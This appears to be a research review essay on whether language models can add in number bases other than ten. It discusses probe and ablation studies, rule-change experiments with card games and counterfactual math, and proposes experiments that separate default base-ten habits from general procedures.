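Llama uses the same 28 neurons to add numbers, months, days and hours, whether they are written in digits or in words. This adder is much more general than a table of answers about the calendar, and it would be unexpected if models only recited.

But although the adder can add different kinds of quantities, it computes base-ten remainders even when the question concerns twelve months or seven days. To answer in another system, the model has to convert the total afterwards, so the whole procedure is general only if the conversion is.

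When asked directly for a remainder, as in "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", Llama did worse than on the questions about months, even though the calculation is nearly the same and the 12 is given explicitly. It also did worse on months as the totals grew, with 68% right for totals from 13 to 24 and 31% for totals from 25 to 36. Both results suggest that the last step in the month calculation is something like a learned list of which total goes with which month, rather than a subtraction that would work for any cycle. This is a guess, since nobody has examined that step.

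Addition in base nine would be even harder than adding months, because the model would have to convert the numerals before adding as well as after. It would have to read 27 as twenty-five, for example, whereas August always stands for 8.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that it is a mistake to assume a single source for all of a model's answers when asking what it understands. In their view, many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer, and the others can override a sound one. They propose asking whether a sound mechanism exists, whether the model uses it at the right times, and whether it controls the answer. These questions are more useful than "reasoning or reciting?" because a model can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Llama's adder is sound and the model uses it at the right time, but it does not control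 the answer to "twenty months after October". Gemma-2's adder is also sound, but in base eight it controls the answer when it shouldn't.

### Numbers as base-ten digits

The preference for base ten seems to begin before any adding takes place. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000 and trained simple decoders, called probes, to recover each number's digits from the models' internal activity. They tried this in many bases. For 27 in base nine, a probe would have to recover a 3 and a 0, because twenty-seven is three nines.

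In base ten, the probes recovered all the digits of numbers not seen in training 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral. In most other bases they succeeded less than 20% of the time, and probes for the whole value at once succeeded less than 1% of the time. The Llama result is more surprising because Mistral receives numbers one digit at a time, while Llama receives every number up to 999 as a single token and so must have learned to split numbers into digits.

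A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Levy and Geva also changed the model's internal activity. The probes place the ten digits around a circle, and moving a digit to the opposite side should change it by 5, turning 375 into 325. The model then produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time and a close one about half of the time, while a random choice would be exactly right 0.1% of the time. The digit representations clearly affect the answer, but because the change failed so often, they are probably not the only way the model represents the number.

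Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that models also add digit by digit. They identified separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, and swapped one group's activity between two sums. When the units group's activity came from 261+512, which is 773, the model answered 347+231 with 573 instead of 578. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The rates were about half as high in the much larger Llama 3 70B. The groups were large, together including about 60% of the neurons in a typical layer of the smaller model. The main experiments avoided carrying, the part of addition that depends most on the base.

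Column addition requires working digit by digit in any base, so this result doesn't mean that models are stuck with base ten. The numeral 27 also has the digits 2 and 7 in base nine, so a model that stores them separately can begin the addition. It still needs to turn 7+2 into 0 with a carry in the units column. We can't tell from the probes whether a model could do this, because Levy and Geva showed the models bare numbers and never mentioned another base.

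Their work affects how we should count intrusion errors. When Llama 3 8B added several numbers at once, about 80% of its errors were in a single digit, and often not in the units. For a sum whose answer is 833, it was more likely to write 823 than 834. The base-ten answer to a base-nine sum is often exactly 10 too low, a difference that usually changes only one digit. A baseline in which slips land on neighbouring numbers would therefore underestimate how often slips produce the base-ten answer in these cases.

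### Removing weights linked to memorization

If a model did base-ten arithmetic by recalling memorized sums, removing its memory should damage its arithmetic. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with OLMo-2 7B in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They divided the model's weights, the values that training adjusts, into components and ranked them by how much the model's predictions across a large sample of text depend on each one. Components near the bottom matter for fewer kinds of text than those near the top, and the researchers found that the model used them more when processing passages it had memorized word for word.

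They then removed the lowest-ranked components from three of the model's layers and tested it again. These are its scores as a percentage of what it scored before:

| Type of task | Score kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Performance on mathematics fell more than on anything except recitation, while logical reasoning hardly changed. In a word problem about sheep in three cities, the edited model reasoned in the same words as before the edit and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it then gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

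Merullo and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. The model may have memorized the arithmetic problems, so removing what it memorized also removes the answers. Or exact calculation may need specialized components that few other tasks use. Such components would rank low however they worked, because most text contains no sums. The researchers add that these components could form a precise and sophisticated mechanism, and they don't claim to know which explanation is right.

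The second reading seems more likely. The 28 neurons in Llama fit it well, since they are very few, essential for addition, and organized by remainders instead of remembered sums. But Llama is a different model, and OLMo-2 may rely more on memory. The edit also didn't separate the two cleanly, since the model kept about two thirds of its mathematical ability and almost none of its memorized text. If the model did arithmetic by recitation, we would expect its arithmetic to have fallen much further, unless it had stored common sums more robustly than quotations.

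The edited model's errors could help show whether it lost remembered sums or a mechanism for adding. If it lost remembered sums, it should do worst on rare ones, much as it lost rare facts far more than common ones in the same study. If it lost a mechanism, its errors should depend on the digits and hardly at all on how common the sum is. The distinction also matters for base nine, because remembered base-ten sums would be useless there, while a damaged adder would produce wrong answers even if the model converted the numbers correctly.

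## Models trained on changed tasks or with the base as an input

Researchers who test a finished language model rarely know how much of its training involved each base. Wu and colleagues, for example, had no counts from GPT-4's training text to confirm that bases 8 and 16 were more common in it than bases 9 and 11. Researchers who train a network themselves know which bases were in its training data and how often each appeared, and they can leave a base out. But they usually have to work with tiny networks, or add a little training to a model whose earlier training is unknown.

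### A network that receives the base

Darade and Thorat trained small transformers from scratch to find a single digit of a number written in a given base. The models receive a decimal number from 0 to 999, a base from 2 to 30 and a digit position, and return the digit in that position. For example, 255 is 313 in base nine (3×81 + 1×9 + 3), so the middle digit is 1. Three ten-layer networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that they had not seen in training.

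But the researchers did not keep any whole base out of training. For each network, they chose 100 numbers and five bases for the test, and held out only the pairs that combined them. If base nine was one of the five, the network had still trained on 900 other numbers in base nine. The digits in any one base follow a simple pattern. In base nine, for example, the units digit repeats every nine numbers and the middle digit changes once every nine. A network could therefore have learned a separate routine for each of the 29 bases and used it to fill in the missing 100 numbers. The networks had not memorized each answer, but we don't know whether they could have handled a new base.

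Darade and Thorat mainly wanted to know how the networks found the digit. The textbook method for a number N, a base B and a position D (counted from the right, starting at 0) is

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where the brackets mean rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For the middle digit of 255 in base nine, B^D is 9, the quotient is 28.3, rounding down gives 28, and the remainder is 1.

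Linear probes could read all three intermediate results (here 9, 28.3 and 28) from the network's activity at the token for the digit position, explaining between 96% and 100% of the variation in these values. A probe for the final digit worked best near the end of the network, where it produces its answer. These results look like the textbook method carried out in order, but probes could also read much of the same information from untrained networks. Training made some of it clearer.

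To test whether the networks used these results, the researchers replaced what the output positions read from the digit-position token with what they would have read there in a different question. For example, the question might ask for the middle base-nine digit of 255, which is 1, and the replacement might come from the same question about 300, whose middle digit is 6. If the output depended on the quotient stored at that token, the answer should change to 6. Replacements from questions with a different number or base never changed the answer. When only the digit position differed, the networks gave the other question's answer 99.84% of the time. The token therefore affected the output only by specifying which digit to give.

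None of the three intermediate results reached the output by this route. A search for the connections that mattered found that the networks mostly carry the number, the base and the position separately and combine them only where they produce the answer. The networks still scored 93.4% with only 28% of the possible links between tokens. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the networks combine the number, base and position, so this step might still involve some form of division.

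These networks made almost no errors, yet they did not follow the textbook steps in the way the probes suggested. Similarly, if a language model always answers 100 to 27+62 in base nine, the absence of intrusion errors shows only that it is not treating the numbers as base ten. It might add in columns, convert to decimal and back, or do something that no textbook describes.

Training also did little to favor a default, because the networks practised on almost the same numbers in every base. However, the separate route for the base is what we would expect if the networks had learned a general procedure with the base as a parameter. The researchers made replacements only at the digit-position token. The obvious next experiment is to replace "nine" with "seven" on the base's route and see whether the answer changes to the base-seven digit.

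### Training with one rule or with many

A language model can acquire a default from fairly little extra training. The clearest demonstration uses a card game in which the player combines four cards with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The prompt states what the jack, queen and king are worth. With a king, a 3, a 2 and a 1, the answer could be 10×2+3+1 if the king is worth 10, but (5−1)×3×2 if it is worth 5.

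Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with all three face cards worth 10 and tested it with them worth 11, 12 and 13. They compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example solutions, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries its own solutions and is rewarded for correct ones. Under the new values, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. In a navigation task, they trained the model with compass directions and tested it with left and right. Fine-tuning lowered the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 1.3%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%.

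Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blamed the training prompts instead. If every prompt says that a king is worth 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still get everything right. To test this, they gave models prompts with new card values but scored the answers by the *old* values, which amounts to counting familiar answers. They also trained models on prompts in which the values varied. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

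| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 12 | New values stated, but right by the old ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, one rule | 71% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| Answers only, varied rules | 82% | 64% | 10% | 0% |
| Written reasoning, one rule | 96% | 91% | 83% | 0% |
| Written reasoning, varied rules | 97% | 93% | 90% | 0% |

In the top row, the model played by the old rule almost as well when the prompt gave the new rule as when it gave the old one. It would probably have failed most of the remaining 32% of hands anyway. Early in training, the model mostly used the values stated in the prompt, but it learned to disregard them as training continued because they never changed. We can't tell from this whether training removed the ability to use them or only overrode it.

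After training on varied rules, the model stopped giving the familiar answers and could use a value of 5 for the face cards, which was not among the training examples the researchers describe. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a model can learn to treat a condition as an input. But the model had practised calculating with fives, because they appear on ordinary cards. It had much less success with 12, a card value it had never practised with, unless it wrote out its reasoning. The new values in the test by Chu and colleagues were also all above 10, so some of their model's failures may have come from difficulty with larger numbers rather than from continuing to use the old rule.

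Qwen2.5 7B did not behave like Llama. After training on answers under one rule, it scored 23% with face cards worth 5, but only 1% of its answers were right by the old rule, so applying the old rule doesn't explain why it lost most of its accuracy. Lin and colleagues chose the best version of each model partly by its scores on these tests, which makes the results look slightly better than they should.

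A new base is a harder change than a new card value because it changes how carrying works. Once the model has replaced the king with a 5, the arithmetic is ordinary.

### Reinforcement learning and contrary-to-fact rules

Reinforcement learning did better than fine-tuning in the experiments by Chu and colleagues, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will follow a changed rule. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models on competition mathematics, rewarding correct final answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite some of the test problems so that each stated a rule that contradicts ordinary mathematics. The 7B model scored 74.80% on the ordinary test and 41.20% on the rewritten problems, and the 3B model scored 64.20% and 36.00%.

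One rewritten problem changes the rule for counting a number's divisors. Normally, you write the number as a product of primes, add one to each exponent and multiply the results. For 12, which is 2² × 3, that gives 3 × 2 = 6. Under the new rule, you add the results instead, which gives 3 + 2 = 5. The model found the right exponents but multiplied as usual and answered 6. Another problem defines speed as time divided by distance, so a car that covers 120 km in 2 hours has a speed of 1/60, but the model answered 60.

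Both wrong answers are intrusion errors, but Chen and colleagues print only three such cases and do not count how many of all the wrong answers were familiar ones. Their conclusion that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning flexibly is therefore too strong. The 7B model also got 41% of the rewritten problems right under scoring that required it to use the new rule.

The drop in accuracy is also hard to attribute to training, since the study gives no scores on the rewritten problems for the models before reinforcement learning. And it compares the whole ordinary test with a rewritten subset, whose problems may have been easier or harder than the test as a whole even before they were rewritten.

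Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable, so flawed problems can explain only part of a 34-point drop. The students did not check whether Gemini's answers were correct. Even when a problem is clear, a model might reasonably treat "speed = time / distance" as a typo, especially if the question seems to call for an answer in kilometres per hour.

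### Training in several bases

No published study seems to have trained a model to add in some bases and tested it in another, or varied the proportions of bases in training to see when the model defaults to one. O'Brien and colleagues tested transfer only between rules with little in common.

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, trained T5, an early language model from Google, on 1,000 additions in base 2, 3, 10 or 19, with numbers of up to 15 decimal digits. Its accuracy was 99.9% in bases 2 and 3, 99.3% in base 10 and 97.6% in base 19. Networks of the same design that had not first been trained on ordinary text scored zero in every base. T5 can't have read many sums in base 19, so its earlier training must have helped in some way other than supplying memorized answers.

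Still, the researchers appear to have trained a separate copy of T5 for each base, so no copy had to choose between bases. A thousand long additions also contain thousands of columns, enough to show each of the 190 single-digit sums in base 19 many times. T5 also had little skill in ordinary addition to unlearn, since when Nogueira and colleagues wrote numbers in the ordinary way, it could barely add two-digit numbers in base ten after training on 1,000 examples. In the base experiment, they marked the place of every digit with an extra token, which made the task much easier but also made the sums look unlike anything in ordinary text.

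Some evidence suggests that training on enough variants of a task produces transfer to new ones. In *Learning to grok*, He, Doshi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to compute the remainder when ax + by is divided by a fixed number p. For example, with a = 2, b = 3 and p = 7, the inputs x = 4 and y = 5 give 23, which leaves a remainder of 2. The networks began to succeed on new pairs of a and b once they had trained on enough different pairs. In deeper networks this ability disappeared as training went on, so a test at the end of training could have missed it. The divisor p, which is the part of the rule most like a base, was the same throughout.

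A model's success on a task it wasn't trained on can also be misleading. In a small side experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five solved additions. Half the prompts had ordinary answers, and half had answers that were 2 too high. The network scored 16.0% on ordinary addition and 10.6% on off-by-two addition, but 75.7% on off-by-*one* addition, which was not in its training. It apparently did not distinguish the two rules and gave answers halfway between them.

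The same thing could happen with number bases. In base eight, 27+62 is 111, and in base ten it is 89. The average of these two written answers is 100, which is the correct answer in base nine. This works because a carry from the units column makes the written answer 2 higher in base eight than in base ten, and 1 higher in base nine. A carry from the next column makes it 20 and 10 higher. A network trained on bases eight and ten could therefore get many base-nine sums right by averaging. Sums like 13+35 would show whether it was averaging. The answers in bases eight and ten are 50 and 48, which average to 49, but the base-nine answer is 48 because nothing carries in base nine.

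A better experiment would start with a language model that adds well in base ten and badly in base nine, but passes a comprehension check in both. Researchers would train it briefly on sums in bases seven and ten, with the base stated each time, and then test it in base nine. Including base ten matters because, as the card game shows, training in base seven alone could teach the model to ignore the stated base. The main explanations predict different results:

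| Explanation | Likely answer to 27+62 in base nine | Practice then needed in base nine |
|---|---|---|
| A stored routine for each base | 89 or 122 | About as much as base seven needed |
| General procedure left at ten | 100 | Little or none |
| Default plus correction | 122 | Some, to learn a new correction |
| Conversion | 100, or 81 if unfinished | Little or none |

The answer 122 comes from carrying at seven in both columns, but also from adding 3 to the base-ten answer for each carry. A model like Gemma-2, which seems to correct base-ten sums, might well produce it. Researchers would find it hard to distinguish a general procedure from a conversion by correct answers alone, so they would need to look at unfinished conversions or intervene inside the model. They should also limit the training to a few dozen sums, because a model could learn a new procedure from a million.

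Training small networks from scratch would show how a default develops. Researchers could give every network the same 1,000 sums in base nine and vary the number of sums in other bases. If the networks learn one procedure for all bases, extra practice in bases seven and eleven should help in base nine. Increasing the number of base-ten sums would show how common a base must be before networks start giving its answers to sums in other bases.

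They would also have to repeat the experiment with the bases in different roles, since some bases may simply be easier. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* reports that, on a calculation that involves multiplying by three, networks needed 3 to 18 times fewer training numbers in bases divisible by three than in bases 2, 8 and 16. When multiplying by three in base six, for instance, the carry depends only on the current digit. Addition has no such reason to favour multiples of three, but it may have others. If base nine is the rare base in one run and the common one in the next, a difference due to practice should favour the common base in each run, while a difference due to the base itself should favour the same base in both.
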